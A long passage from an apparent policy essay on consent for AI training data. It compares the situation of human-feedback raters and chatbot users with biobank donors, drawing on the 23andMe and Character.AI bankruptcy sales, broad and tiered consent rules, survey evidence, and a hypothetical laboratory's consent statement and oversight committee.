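An organization that holds data can also fail. *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* finds that biobanks fail far more often because they lack a business plan, a succession plan or public trust than because they lack freezers. When a commercial holder fails, its creditors have a claim on the assets it can sell, which may include the data.

US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal information if a company told people that it would not pass their information to unaffiliated parties and still had that policy when it filed for bankruptcy. The company may sell the information only if the sale fits the policy, or if an independent privacy ombudsman has been appointed and the court approves the sale. Before approving it, the court must consider the circumstances and find that no one has shown that the sale would break other laws. The rule does not require consent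 from the people whose information is sold.

The home DNA-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. The company had told them in its privacy statement that it might transfer their information in a bankruptcy or sale, and that the statement would still apply to it. That June, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued, arguing that the company needed each customer's express consent before selling such data.

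Four days later, Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025) reported that the company's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, and the nonprofit TTAM Research Institute had won the auction. They offered $305 million, nearly $50 million more than the drug company Regeneron, and agreed to new limits on how they would use the data. TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policies and to let customers delete their data or leave research. All but a few of the states then dropped their objections, and the judge approved the sale without requiring new consent. By then about 1.9 million customers had asked for their data to be deleted.

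Character.AI, whose users hold long conversations with invented characters, went bankrupt in October 2026. The company had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). But it planned to auction its platform together with the chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists. The planned sale also included IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given flagged users.

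In October, officials from 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reports that the 48-page draft contract the company filed on 5 November contained none of them. The company then chose a lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the company asked the court to let it keep the bidder's financial backer confidential. It later named the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, and a judge approved the bidder on 24 November, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*.

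By then the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, who filed a formal objection. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and it could have resold the data. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) adds that users had no way to delete their data before the transfer. According to the article, a buyer might want the chats because developers use long, emotionally candid dialogue to make chatbots sound more human and to keep people using them.

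Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, up from its original offer of $10 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that user information will move with the platform, except for under-18s' accounts and associated data. The court still had to approve the sale, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

Character.AI says this is not a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will run the service and users will keep their characters and chat histories. The argument has some merit. Many users would be upset to lose a conversation they had kept up for months, and the service could hardly continue for them without their histories. But wanting a new owner to store a chat is different from wanting it to train another model on the chat. The announcement mentions high privacy standards but sets no limit on training.

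Leaving out the minors' accounts met one of the states' main demands, but the buyer is also getting Character.AI's models. If the company trained any of them on minors' chats, withholding the accounts does not remove the effects of that training. Anyone who wants to withdraw data after training faces the same problem.

After 23andMe's bankruptcy, its customers had better protection than Character.AI's users had been offered by early December, but little of it came from their original consent. 23andMe had warned its customers that a sale might happen, whereas Character.AI had told its users that it did not sell personal information. 23andMe's customers were protected mostly because the buyer wanted to carry on much the same business and accepted limits to get the deal through, and contributors cannot count on finding such a buyer.

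### Which causes carry over to human feedback

Each dispute had a different main cause. In Arizona, the consent form covered more than the conversation had. In Texas, people had not consented to research. LifeGene's purpose was too vague for the regulator, and UK Biobank permitted uses that some volunteers found unwelcome. In the bankruptcies, a new holder took over the data. None of these causes is specific to blood or DNA, although some of the resulting harms are.

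The gap between what a consent form says and what people are told in conversation is probably the easiest problem to reproduce in AI training. A vendor's project brief may describe a helpful chat assistant, while the contract gives the client every right in the work. In a dispute, the laboratory would cite the contract, much as Markow cited her form, and the raters would remember the brief. A laboratory could test for this gap cheaply by having a sample of raters read all the documents and then asking them what their work may be used for. If they all answer "a chatbot", they have not learned about the coding agent or the defence ministry from the contract.

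Missing consent mostly affects users. Someone who never saw a training setting accepted only a service, much as the parents in Texas did. People whom users describe in chats are in a similar position, since they may not know the conversations exist. The Texas settlement also suggests that a company should record what each contributor agreed to and keep that record with the data. Otherwise, a court or regulator that finds a fault in the consent may have to act on the whole dataset.

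AI companies face LifeGene's problem wherever a similar rule on purposes applies. "Improving our models" is surely no more specific than "future research", and LifeGene at least named a field, genes and health. But data protection law covers only personal data, so a company might avoid it by removing the link between raters and their comparisons. Raters could still object to a use, but they would have no regulator to take up their objection.

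Permitted but unwelcome uses are the hardest to prevent. However carefully the consent terms are drafted, any range of uses wide enough to be useful will include some that a particular contributor dislikes. The hypothetical laboratory could truthfully describe its persuasion model as research into clear communication, and a committee could approve it in good faith. Contributors would then need a way to refuse particular kinds of use, or at least to learn about them in time to withdraw.

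Raters would also need to find out about the new use, which is harder for them than for donors. Tilousi learned of the migration research through a dissertation defence, and UK Biobank publishes summaries of the projects it approves. Scientists generally want to publish their work, but a company that reuses old comparisons for a new model does not usually announce it, and raters bound by secrecy rules cannot easily work it out among themselves. A lack of disputes over human feedback is therefore weak evidence that contributors are content.

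Transferring human feedback to a new holder may cause even more trouble than transferring biological samples, because a buyer can copy a dataset at almost no cost, while a blood sample gets used up. The bankruptcy rule also protects only personal information that the company made a promise about. A vendor's client that owns a set of comparisons without the raters' names has usually promised the raters nothing, so its creditors could sell the set like any other asset.

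Some of the harm in the earlier cases depends on properties of genetic data that a single click, recording that someone prefers answer A to answer B, does not have. DNA can identify a person even after a biobank removes their name. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* notes that enough genetic information may allow re-identification by itself, although US rules treat samples without identifying details as outside the regulation of research on people. A genome also reveals something about parents, siblings and children who never consented, and people cannot change their genome after a leak.

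For privacy, a company should treat stored conversations more like genetic data and bare comparisons more like survey answers. TechSpot notes that conversations with a companion bot are hard to anonymise when they are linked to an account, and people type names, workplaces and illnesses into them. Users also write about their relatives, though a chat reveals only what they chose to mention, whereas a genome reveals information about relatives whether or not the donor intended it.

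Unexpected uses of data can harm a group, including members who provided none. The Havasupai objected partly because research on individual donors produced claims about the whole tribe, including people who had given no blood. The comparisons that raters make to train AI can have a similar but milder effect. If most of a laboratory's raters for one language come from a single region, their choices show what people there find convincing, and someone could use a model trained on those choices to persuade neighbours who never rated anything.

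The migration studies, however, would have offended the tribe's donors even if every sample had been anonymous, because the researchers had used the donors' own blood as evidence against a belief about where their people came from. A pacifist whose ratings improved a targeting system could make the same kind of complaint, even if the rater's name were removed from the data.

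## Broad consent: one agreement to a described range of uses

Most biobanks ask donors for permission once, when they join. Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019), in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, explain why asking again for each study is hard. Researchers may reuse the samples dozens or hundreds of times a year, sometimes decades after the donors enrolled. Repeated requests would take money from research, and donors who didn't reply might differ from those who did, which would bias the results. Under broad consent, donors instead agree to a range of research and to a process for deciding which studies fall within it. An AI laboratory could ask its raters for the same kind of consent if it had a process for deciding which uses were covered that they could reasonably trust.

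### From the consent form to a later study

The consent form describes the range of permitted uses. *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* (Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove, 2025) quotes the form that UK Biobank's volunteers signed, which allows long-term use of their information "for health-related research purposes (even after my incapacity or death)". That range is very wide, but it excludes some uses of the data, such as setting the price of someone's insurance.

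Some German ethics boards approved broad consent forms and others refused them, so a working party of the boards wrote a standard one. *A template for broad consent in biobank research* (Strech, Bein and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 53 German medical ethics boards accepted it. Donors read that the biobank supports research into preventing, diagnosing and treating disease, and that some aims and uses of future research are still unknown. The template also instructs each biobank to describe its own scope as specifically as possible. Existing forms were often much worse. Strech and colleagues checked 30 of them against 41 issues that a form might need to cover. The median form covered about 25 and the least complete covered nine. Only nine of the 30 forms mentioned future developments and changes, even though their purpose was to get permission for future research.

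Forms usually state some limits as well. UK Biobank, for instance, promised to resist police requests for access unless a court ordered it to comply.

Researchers who want to use the collection apply to the access committee and describe their project. The committee checks that the project falls within the scope and that the applicants are genuine researchers. If the project would use up scarce samples, the committee also considers whether the project is worth the loss. Successful applicants sign a contract that limits them to the approved project and forbids them to try to identify donors.

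An ethics board may also review the project, and in some places it reviews every study. UK Biobank instead has a general approval from a British research ethics committee, which it must renew every five years. Most projects go ahead under that approval without a separate ethics application.

Donors then hear about the research through newsletters or a website. They don't have to decide anything in response, but they can withdraw if they dislike what they read.

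### The elements in the Common Rule

According to *Implementing Regulatory Broad Consent Under the Revised Common Rule* (2021), US regulators first proposed making broad consent the only route to later research on all biospecimens, including those that no longer identified anyone. After public comments, they made it optional. Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) reports that since the 2018 version of the Common Rule, researchers have been able to ask for consent to later studies at the same time as consent to the initial one.

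The option covers storing and reusing identifiable information or specimens that someone collected for another study or for a purpose other than research, such as medical care. Under 45 CFR 46.116(d), in the Code of Federal Regulations, the person must receive:

- the usual information about foreseeable risks, expected benefits, confidentiality, and the right to refuse or stop without penalty;
- where relevant, notice that specimens may produce commercial profit, whether the person will share in it, and whether the research might include whole genome sequencing;
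- a general description of the types of research, with enough information that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit them;
- a description of the information or specimens, whether the holder might share them, and what types of institutions or researchers might use them;
- the periods of storage and of research use, either of which may be indefinite;
- a statement that the person will not hear the details of specific studies and might have refused some of them, unless the holder plans to provide those details;
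- a statement that the person may not receive clinically relevant results, unless it is certain that they will;
- contacts for questions about rights, storage and use, and for reporting harm.

An ethics board cannot drop any of these elements, although it can often drop parts of ordinary consent. Oddly, though, the rule exempts broad consent forms from beginning with a short summary of the key reasons for and against taking part, which it requires of ordinary consent forms.

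The reasonable person standard in the third item is the most useful part for AI. A rater who was told about "a helpful chat assistant" would reasonably expect the laboratory to train next year's chat assistant on the same comparisons, but a reasonable person seems unlikely to expect a licence to a defence ministry. The statement that people might have refused some of the studies is also useful because it is unusually candid and only one sentence long. None of the chatbot terms or platform contracts described earlier contains anything like it.

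Broad consent also reduces the review that later research needs. Guidance from HHS, the US health department, describes two exemptions from the rest of the rule, one for storing the material and one for later studies, both of which require limited review by an ethics board. For storage, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the board must confirm that the broad consent meets the legal requirements and is properly documented. If the holder changes how it keeps the material for research, the board also checks the privacy protections. For a later study, the board checks privacy again and decides whether the study falls within the scope of the consent, but it does not have to repeat the full assessment of risks and benefits. Researchers who plan to return individual results to participants cannot use this exemption.

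Limited review is a reasonable way to stop data that people agreed to share for diabetes research from being used in a migration study. It is less useful when the consent is broad, because a board that only checks whether a study fits "research on health" will almost always find that it does.

### Why few institutions seem to use it

Nobody appears to have a full count of the institutions that use the Common Rule's version of broad consent, but institutions have little reason to use it. In autumn 2017, before the new rule applied, 24 of 61 US medical research centres in a federally funded network had no policy on consent to future contact, data sharing or specimen research. The other 37 had a policy, were writing one or had some related practice, often based on the consent forms for individual studies.

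The University of Oregon says on its *Broad Consent* page that its ethics board does not plan to offer broad consent, because investigators would need a sophisticated system to track who had agreed to what. It adds that researchers can instead get consent for the specific study, ask the board to waive consent, or remove the identifiers.

*Genomics, Big Data, and Broad Consent* explains that if someone refuses broad consent, no ethics board may later waive consent for research on their identifiable material. The rule was meant to protect people, and a refusal should surely count, but it also penalises institutions that ask. They lose the chance of a waiver for everyone who says no, which they would have kept by never asking.

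AI laboratories are in a similar position. If a contract gives a laboratory the raters' comparisons outright, asking the raters for broad consent could only limit what it may do with them. The laboratory would therefore need another reason to ask, such as a legal duty, pressure from raters, or a belief that asking is right.

### What international guidelines add

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) publishes ethical guidelines for health research. *Analysis of compliance and language use in broad informed consent forms* cites them for detailed guidance on collecting and storing specimens for later use. The 2016 guidelines accept broad consent for unspecified research only if it is properly governed, and they distinguish it from blanket consent. The consent form should state the biobank's purpose, its access rules, the foreseeable uses, any commercial aims,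 and how donors can stay informed.

The World Medical Association takes a similar position in its Declaration of Taipei on health databases and biobanks. Consent to "multiple and indefinite uses" is valid only if people have received adequate information about matters including the purpose, risks, access, privacy and governance. An independent ethics committee must approve the biobank's creation and the uses of its material, and check that the original consent is sufficient for each planned use. The governance arrangements must also settle in advance what will happen if the biobank closes or changes owner. Rothstein and colleagues quote a further provision that lets people alter their consent or withdraw identifiable data at any time, which then applies to future uses.

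The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki covers medical research in general. Its 2024 revision requires free and informed consent for the collection, storage and "foreseeable secondary use" of identifiable data and biological material. For collections with indefinite uses, it refers to the rules in the Declaration of Taipei and requires an ethics committee to approve the collection and monitor its use.

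These documents require more than the Common Rule does. A US institution can comply with the elements in 46.116(d) without an access committee and without telling donors who will make decisions. Under the Declaration of Taipei, a person who does not know about the governance arrangements has not validly consented. None of the three documents binds an AI company that collects chatbot ratings, but a duty to plan for a change of owner would have helped Character.AI's users when the bankrupt company put its platform up for auction in 2026.

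### Whether consent to unknown research is informed

Critics of broad consent say that informed consent requires people to know what they are agreeing to, and biobank donors can't know what studies will follow. Mikkelsen and colleagues report the criticism that broad consent is merely a pragmatic way to let research continue without telling people about its specific risks and benefits. Rothstein and colleagues add that a healthy 25-year-old may happily give researchers access to all their future medical records and later develop an addiction or a mental illness that they would rather keep private. They may have a right to withdraw, but few people remember a form they signed decades ago.

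Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, reply that the critics have misidentified what donors agree to. People often leave later decisions to somebody else. A diner can ask a friend to order for them, and nobody thinks the diner's autonomy has suffered. The diner needs to know something about how the friend will choose, but not which dish will arrive. Likewise, donors need to know who will decide about future studies, what values will guide those decisions and what the research is for. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* similarly describes broad consent as consent to governance rather than directly to research.

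This reply succeeds against the claim that broad consent can never be informed. A donor who understands a biobank's purpose, committee and rules knows they are agreeing to let this committee apply these rules. This is consistent with O'Neill's point that people consent under a description, because "the committee will decide" is also a description.

But the same point limits what the reply can defend. Suppose the invented laboratory tells raters that "an independent committee" will review new uses of their comparisons. The committee is actually three employees appointed by the head of product, who see only a one-line summary of each project and have never refused one. The raters agreed to independent review and didn't get it, so their consent does not cover the uses that the committee approved. The laboratory could not defend those uses by saying that the raters had trusted the process, because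 the process described to them did not exist.

The laboratory could avoid this by telling raters that three employees will advise on new uses and that the company will make the final decision. Raters who accept those terms have given informed consent, but it is nearly blanket consent with some advice attached. Sheehan's reply therefore works for a weak process only if contributors know the process is weak, and then their consent protects them very little. Most people who really understood the terms might also want more money.

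The restaurant example also makes broad consent look better than it should. The friend usually has no stake in which dish the diner eats, and the diner sees the food before eating it. A laboratory's committee would be deciding about uses that could earn the laboratory a lot of money, and a rater might never find out what the committee had approved.

Sheehan and colleagues also argue that donors should have a choice about joining and a right to leave, but not the authority to set the terms. Airline passengers choose whether to fly but cannot redirect the plane, and volunteers on an overseas aid programme cannot redesign it, whereas a sandwich shop rightly lets customers choose their own fillings. Sheehan and colleagues think research is more like the flight and the aid programme, because it needs expertise and stable participation and exists to help future patients.

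The airline comparison is weak because passengers know the destination before they board. If the airline flew them somewhere more profitable, it could not reasonably claim that they had agreed to let the pilot decide. The aid programme is a better comparison, but its organisers have authority partly because the programme helps people in need. Sheehan and colleagues use similar reasoning when they describe research institutions as responsible to society and appeal to "the general ethical nature of most researchers". A company that sells access to its models may do a lot of good, but expertise alone does not give it this authority. It would have to show contributors that someone other than its shareholders can hold it to its purpose.

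Defenders of broad consent also call for oversight after the donor has signed. Sheehan and colleagues want a governance body with expertise, independence, openness and representation, among other qualities, that includes patient representatives and members of the public. In their view, it should follow the original purpose of the collection and may ask for consent again after a major change of policy. Mikkelsen and colleagues defend broad consent only in a "deep" form, with strong ethical review and continuous communication. They argue that the main dangers to donors are leaks and research that violates donors' values, and that both depend more on how the biobank is run than on the details of any one study.

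### What the public accepts

Public support for broad consent is mixed in surveys. In 2016 Nanibaa' Garrison and colleagues published a systematic review of 48 studies of Americans' views on biobanks. *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent* summarises the review as finding that slight majorities supported broad consent when it was the only option, but only a minority favoured it when tiered or study-by-study consent was also offered. Support was higher when researchers had removed identifying details from the samples.

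A biobank that asks people only whether they accept broad consent may therefore overestimate how much they like it. Chatbot companies could make the same mistake, because even if most users leave a training switch on, they might prefer a menu that let them exclude military or commercial uses.

*Understanding the Public’s Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent* reports a June 2014 survey of 1,599 people selected to represent the US population. They read about a fictional biobank and judged five consent policies. One policy, labeled "blanket consent" in the survey, let the biobank use donations in any future study that a committee had reviewed for its benefit to society and its protection of privacy. At the other extreme, the biobank would ask for permission before every study.

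| Policy | Found it unacceptable | Chose it as the worst of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Any future study, with committee review | 44% | 38% |
| Three modified versions of that policy | 28% to 35% | 4% to 7% |
| New consent for every study | 43% | 45% |

The respondents also considered seven kinds of research that might trouble them morally, such as research to make abortion safer and more effective, and said whether they would still donate under the committee policy in each case. The kind of research people objected to made little difference to their preferences among the policies, but those who would refuse to donate in more of the seven cases were more likely to call the committee policy the worst.

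People who dislike broad consent tend to object to several kinds of research, which makes it harder to write a list of excluded uses. A biobank could exclude the most controversial kind and still not satisfy many of them. A committee with a mandate to protect privacy doesn't seem to address their objections either, because the respondents knew about the committee and objected to what the research was for.

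The survey is limited because about 40 percent of the people approached did not complete it, and those who did committed to nothing by answering questions about a fictional biobank. Actual enrolment is not much better evidence. UK Biobank invited more than nine million people to recruit half a million volunteers, and those who disliked the terms could ignore the invitation.

### The scope problem in AI

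Future uses may be harder to describe for AI than for medical research. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, call this the scope problem. People often don't know that a developer is using their data, and even when they do, they cannot foresee what a trained system will produce. In their example, a voice actor agrees to record speech for audiobook narration, but the resulting model could also imitate the actor making political endorsements or giving financial advice.

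Consent is still possible in this example, because broad consent requires people to understand only the types of use. People who agree to medical research cannot foresee every finding either. The actor could agree to audiobooks and nothing else, and the company could keep to that by controlling what customers do with the model. Controlling access to the recordings would not be enough, because once the company has trained the model, a customer can put the actor's voice to a new use without asking for the recordings. A biobank's access committee controls samples and data, but a committee for AI training would also need to control the models.

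The actor also has a grievance that most raters would not share, because a rater's comparison of two answers doesn't enable a model to impersonate the rater.

Brain research shows what can happen when developers apply old consents to general-purpose models. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learn from large collections of brain recordings. Developers used to need labelled data for each task, so recordings of seizures mostly went into systems for detecting seizures. They can train a brain foundation model without labels, by hiding part of a recording and training the model to predict it, and later adapt the model to whatever task they like.

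Hanley and colleagues argue that the need for labels unintentionally protected donors by keeping later uses fairly close to what they might have expected. That protection is now gone. Several brain foundation models use clinical recordings from more than 14,000 patients at Temple University Hospital. Emotiv, which trained on these recordings and its own proprietary data, specialises in neuromarketing and consumer wellness. Hanley and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which academics release a model openly and a surveillance company turns it into a product that monitors employees' stress and attention. Nothing about the technology would prevent this.

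Human feedback never had this protection, because nothing in a comparison ties it to one product. Raters therefore start in the position the Temple patients reached only after the technology changed.

Hanley and colleagues propose interim safeguards. New consent forms should disclose that the data may be used to train general-purpose models and that later uses may be commercial and unrelated to medicine. Before using old data, developers should read the original consent terms. If those terms were not written with this kind of training in mind, developers should leave the data out unless they have further authorisation or "a robust justification". When developers combine datasets with different terms in one model, the strictest terms should apply to all the data.

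The exception for a robust justification is probably too generous, since developers would be judging their own reasons. The rule about the strictest terms is more promising. If one dataset in a hundred forbade military use, a laboratory would have to bar military use of the whole model or train without that dataset. Many laboratories would drop the dataset, which would still keep its contributors' data out of military use, as they had asked.

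### Contributors who do not read the terms

Broad consent also depends on people knowing that they are leaving decisions to someone else. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) tested how people respond to information about AI training. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the proposal is rejected, both players get nothing, so a person who rejects an unfair offer gives up the money they were offered.

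In the first experiment, some participants could choose whether their decisions would train an AI, and could read how the training would affect future participants. Most opted in, and most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading it played much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In the second experiment, Treiman and colleagues compared brief and detailed explanations. People spent about as much time on the detailed explanation as on the brief one, and the extra detail did not change how they played.

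Participants chose whether to read, so those who did may have cared more about fairness from the start. The game also had small stakes. Still, the results suggest that a longer form would not fix broad consent. If contributors agree without reading, a careful list of excluded uses limits what the company may do but does not make their consent better informed.

The finding supports having a committee, because someone has to examine later uses if contributors won't. But a contributor who never read that a committee exists has not decided to trust it, so Sheehan's defence doesn't cover them. A laboratory could reduce this problem by putting one sentence next to the button, such as "A committee may approve uses that you would have refused." It could also ask contributors one question about that sentence before accepting their choice. This suits paid raters better than chatbot users, because the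 laboratory can pay raters for the two minutes it takes.

Developers may not welcome contributors who read the consent terms carefully. Treiman and colleagues warn that informed and uninformed people produce systematically different data, so a laboratory that wants uniform comparisons would have some reason to prefer that either everyone reads the terms or nobody does.

### A scope statement for the invented laboratory

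Suppose the invented laboratory decided to ask its raters for broad consent before collecting any comparisons. An outline of the statement might read:

- We will use your comparisons to train and test general-purpose assistants, including ones that write and run software.
- We will not use the comparisons, or any model trained on them, for weapons, military targeting, covert surveillance, or research on influencing people without their knowledge.
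- We will not license such a model to an armed force or an intelligence agency.
- A data use committee will decide on any use that this statement does not clearly cover. It can refuse, and we must obey. Contributors elect half of its members, and no member works for us.
- The committee will also review any model that passes a published threshold of ability before we release it.
- We will send you a summary of the committee's decisions twice a year. We will not ask you about individual uses, and you might have refused some of them.
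- We will stop using your comparisons in new training after five years unless you agree again.
- Anyone who buys the comparisons or the models must accept these terms. If a buyer will not, we will delete the comparisons before the sale.

The five-year limit is based on Rothstein and colleagues, who suggest about five years of access to people's future health records. The laboratory should lose little because of the limit, since old comparisons become less useful as models change.

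The statement handles the persuasion model best. It excludes research on covert influence and would send research on clear communication to the committee if there were any doubt. But researchers could describe the project as harmless, as Heliospect did when it left embryos out of its application to UK Biobank. The committee would therefore need to see test results and marketing plans as well as the researchers' summary.

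It also deals fairly well with the defence licence. The laboratory knows who its direct customers are and can turn down a ministry. It has less control over a contractor that buys ordinary access through a cloud company and then works for the ministry, so it would have to put the exclusion into its contracts with resellers and check that they enforce it. If it published the model for anyone to download, the exclusion would have almost no effect.

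The coding agent is within the scope because the statement mentions assistants that write and run software. The statement describes the kind of product, but neither the raters nor the laboratory can know how capable the agent will be. The committee's review at a threshold gives the raters some protection if the agent turns out to be able to break into other people's computers. The committee could delay the release or demand safeguards, but by then the laboratory would already have used the comparisons to train the agent. To prevent this, a committee would have to review large training runs before they start, using forecasts that might be wrong.

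The sale is the hardest of the four to control. A solvent laboratory can refuse buyers who reject the terms, and a contract can bind the first buyer. In a bankruptcy, creditors will press for the highest price, and a court may not treat a promise to raters as binding on the new owner. The laboratory could guard against this by placing the comparisons in a separate trust and taking only a licence to use them. Its creditors could then claim the licence but not the comparisons, though they might still get the models. Few companies would give up that much control voluntarily.

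None of this would authorise new uses of the 200,000 comparisons that the laboratory already holds, because those raters were told only about a chat assistant. But there are only 1,000 raters, so the laboratory could ask them to agree to the new terms. If 700 agreed, it could use 140,000 comparisons more widely and the other 60,000 only for the chat assistant, which would be a small loss for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

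### Who would sit on the committee

No leading AI laboratory appears to have a body that approves new uses of human feedback and answers to the people who gave it. Some have bodies with other tasks, such as the committee OpenAI's board created to oversee safety and security decisions and the Long-Term Benefit Trust Anthropic set up to choose some of its directors. These bodies might well stop a dangerous use of a model, but contributors don't elect their members and have no right to complain to them about how a laboratory used their ratings.

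Meta has come closer to the necessary structure, though for a different purpose. In 2020 its Oversight Board began hearing appeals over posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta promised to follow the board's rulings on individual posts. This shows that a large technology company can agree to let outsiders overrule it in particular cases, but it may be less willing when the decision concerns a major customer.

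Biobanks do not set a very high standard here either. UK Biobank's access committee answers to the organisation's own board, not to the volunteers. In its early years UK Biobank also had an outside Ethics and Governance Council, which could criticise it in public but had no veto. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* says that a governance committee should include participants. This is a modest requirement, since the other members of a large committee could easily outvote one or two participants.

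Electing committee members would be harder for raters than for donors. A biobank knows who its donors are, but a laboratory that buys comparisons through a vendor may not know any of the raters' names. The vendor could run the election, but it would have to relax its secrecy rules enough for candidates to say which laboratory they wanted to oversee and for elected members to tell their voters what the committee had approved.

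An existing organisation could nominate members instead. Pistilli and Trevelin mention agreements between the US actors' union SAG-AFTRA and two AI voice companies, which give actors some say over how the companies use their voices. Raters are scattered across many countries and vendors, so no union could represent them all, but some have begun to organise. Data workers in Kenya, for example, have formed a Data Labelers Association. A laboratory that wanted a credible committee could offer such a group a seat now, without waiting for a complete electoral roll.

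## Tiered consent: choosing among categories of use

People must accept or refuse broad consent as a whole, whereas tiered consent lets them choose from a list of uses. Biobanks have offered such lists for years, and many people who receive one refuse at least one use. An AI laboratory could easily write a similar list but would find it hard to act on people's choices, because the same trained model may serve almost all of the laboratory's customers.

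### How a biobank uses the answers

According to Mikkelsen and colleagues, the tiers usually cover particular diseases, public or private research, identified or anonymous use, and particular fields or institutions. Some forms also let people choose which findings about themselves to receive. *Whole genome sequencing in (recurrent) glioblastoma* gives an example in which patients choose among packages of unexpected results, including one for inherited risks of treatable or preventable diseases.

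Mackenzie's Mission, an Australian project, screened couples for genes that could give their children a severe disease. It also asked them ten optional questions about later research, which they could answer with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026) describe the questions in *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*. Four of the ten were about who could use the samples and data: universities, non-profit organisations, governments or companies. Three were about the type of research: general, medical, or on populations and ancestry. The project based its categories on the Data Use Ontology, a standard vocabulary for the permitted uses of genomic data.

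A standard vocabulary helps because people's answers have to stay with the data for years and mean the same thing to whoever holds it next. Wiertz and Boldt warn that without a clear process for storing people's choices, nobody can guarantee that later researchers will follow them. Storing them need not be difficult. Tamuhla, Tiffin and Allie (2022), in *An e-consent framework for tiered informed consent for human genomic research*, built a tiered form as a template for REDCap, an existing research database program.

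Once donors' answers are in a database, software can filter requests. Suppose a drug company wants data for a diabetes study that it will run abroad. The biobank records that the request requires consent to diabetes research, commercial use and transfer abroad, and the software releases data only from donors who said yes to all three. A donor who accepted everything except commercial use is excluded from this request, but would be included if a foreign university ran the same study. Someone still has to check that the company described its study accurately, because the software only compares labels. Mackenzie's Mission had not finished connecting people's choices to the systems that release data, which Haas and colleagues list as future work.

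### The McGuire trial

The best-known experiment on tiered consent took place at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston. Between January 2008 and August 2009, Amy McGuire and colleagues recruited people who were joining one of six genome studies. The question was how widely researchers could share the participants' genomic data. Public release would let anyone see it online, while restricted release would put it in a database that researchers must apply to use.

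*To share or not to share* (2011) reports that 323 people took part, each of whom received one of three consent documents at random. D’Abramo, Schildmann and Vollmann (2015) explain the differences in *Research participants’ perceptions and views on consent for biobank research*:

- The traditional document (110 people) asked for consent to public release and gave no alternative.
- The binary document (103 people) let them choose between public release and no release.
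- The tiered document (110 people) let them choose public release, restricted release or no release.

At a follow-up visit, the researchers explained all three documents to everyone and let them choose again.

| | Before the explanation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | 83.9% | 53.1% |
| Restricted release | not reported separately | 33.1% |
| No release | not reported separately | 13.7% |

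Only one person declined to be in a genome study because of concerns about data sharing.

Some of this fall was inevitable. Two thirds of the participants had not been offered restricted release the first time, and a third had been offered no choice at all, so the 83.9 percent partly reflects the options on the form. The follow-up visit gave people a much fuller explanation, and the overall figures cannot separate its effect from that of the new options. The explanation probably mattered a good deal. *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research* (Pereira, Gibbs and McGuire, 2014) reports that 54 percent of the trial participants surveyed could not recall whom they had agreed to share their data with or had not understood that public release meant anyone on the internet could access the data.

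Even so, more than half of the participants wanted public release after hearing about the alternatives. Pereira and colleagues use this to argue against restricting everyone's data, because that would override the wishes of people who understand and accept the risk. They also point out that many of the participants were seriously ill, trusted their doctors and badly wanted to help research. Raters have no comparable reason to be generous to an AI company, so they might well refuse more often.

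The Texas Cancer Research Biobank tried a simpler form of tiered consent. Everyone who joined had to accept restricted release, and their only choice was whether to allow public release as well. Of 194 people, 122 allowed it. The biobank then gave 37 of those 122 a session explaining public release, and 14 changed their minds afterwards. It would publish data only from people who could show they understood what they had agreed to, and 19 of the remaining 23 could.

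A laboratory could copy this procedure for its most sensitive tier. It would be too slow to use with every chatbot user, but a laboratory that wanted 1,000 raters to approve a defence licence could take the time to explain the licence properly, and should expect some to drop out.

### Whether a menu makes people more willing

*Public attitudes toward consent and data sharing in biobank research* (2017), a much larger study, surveyed 13,000 patients of 11 US healthcare systems and described one of three imaginary biobanks to each. The first offered tiered consent and controlled access to the data, the second broad consent and controlled access, and the third broad consent and open sharing. Overall, 66 percent said they would take part, and this share did not differ among the three groups.

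This does not contradict the McGuire trial, since each survey respondent saw only one arrangement and decided whether to join. Nearly everyone in the McGuire trial also stayed in the genome studies, though a large share changed the terms. The survey's main weakness is that only 15.8 percent of eligible patients completed it. Among those who did, *Studying the impact of translational genomic research* reports that Black respondents and people with less education, lower incomes or less trust in researchers were more reluctant to join.

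*A Survey of U.S Adults' Opinions*, which had 2,601 respondents, did find an advantage for menus. Under a menu of choices, 75 percent said they would share samples and information, compared with 64 percent under broad consent. But the gap practically disappeared when the description mentioned a website where people could see which studies were using their information. Some of the people who ask for a menu may mostly want to know how their information is used. AI laboratories tell raters so little that publishing a list of uses might make them more willing to consent than a menu would, though it would not let them refuse any use.

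### How many questions to ask

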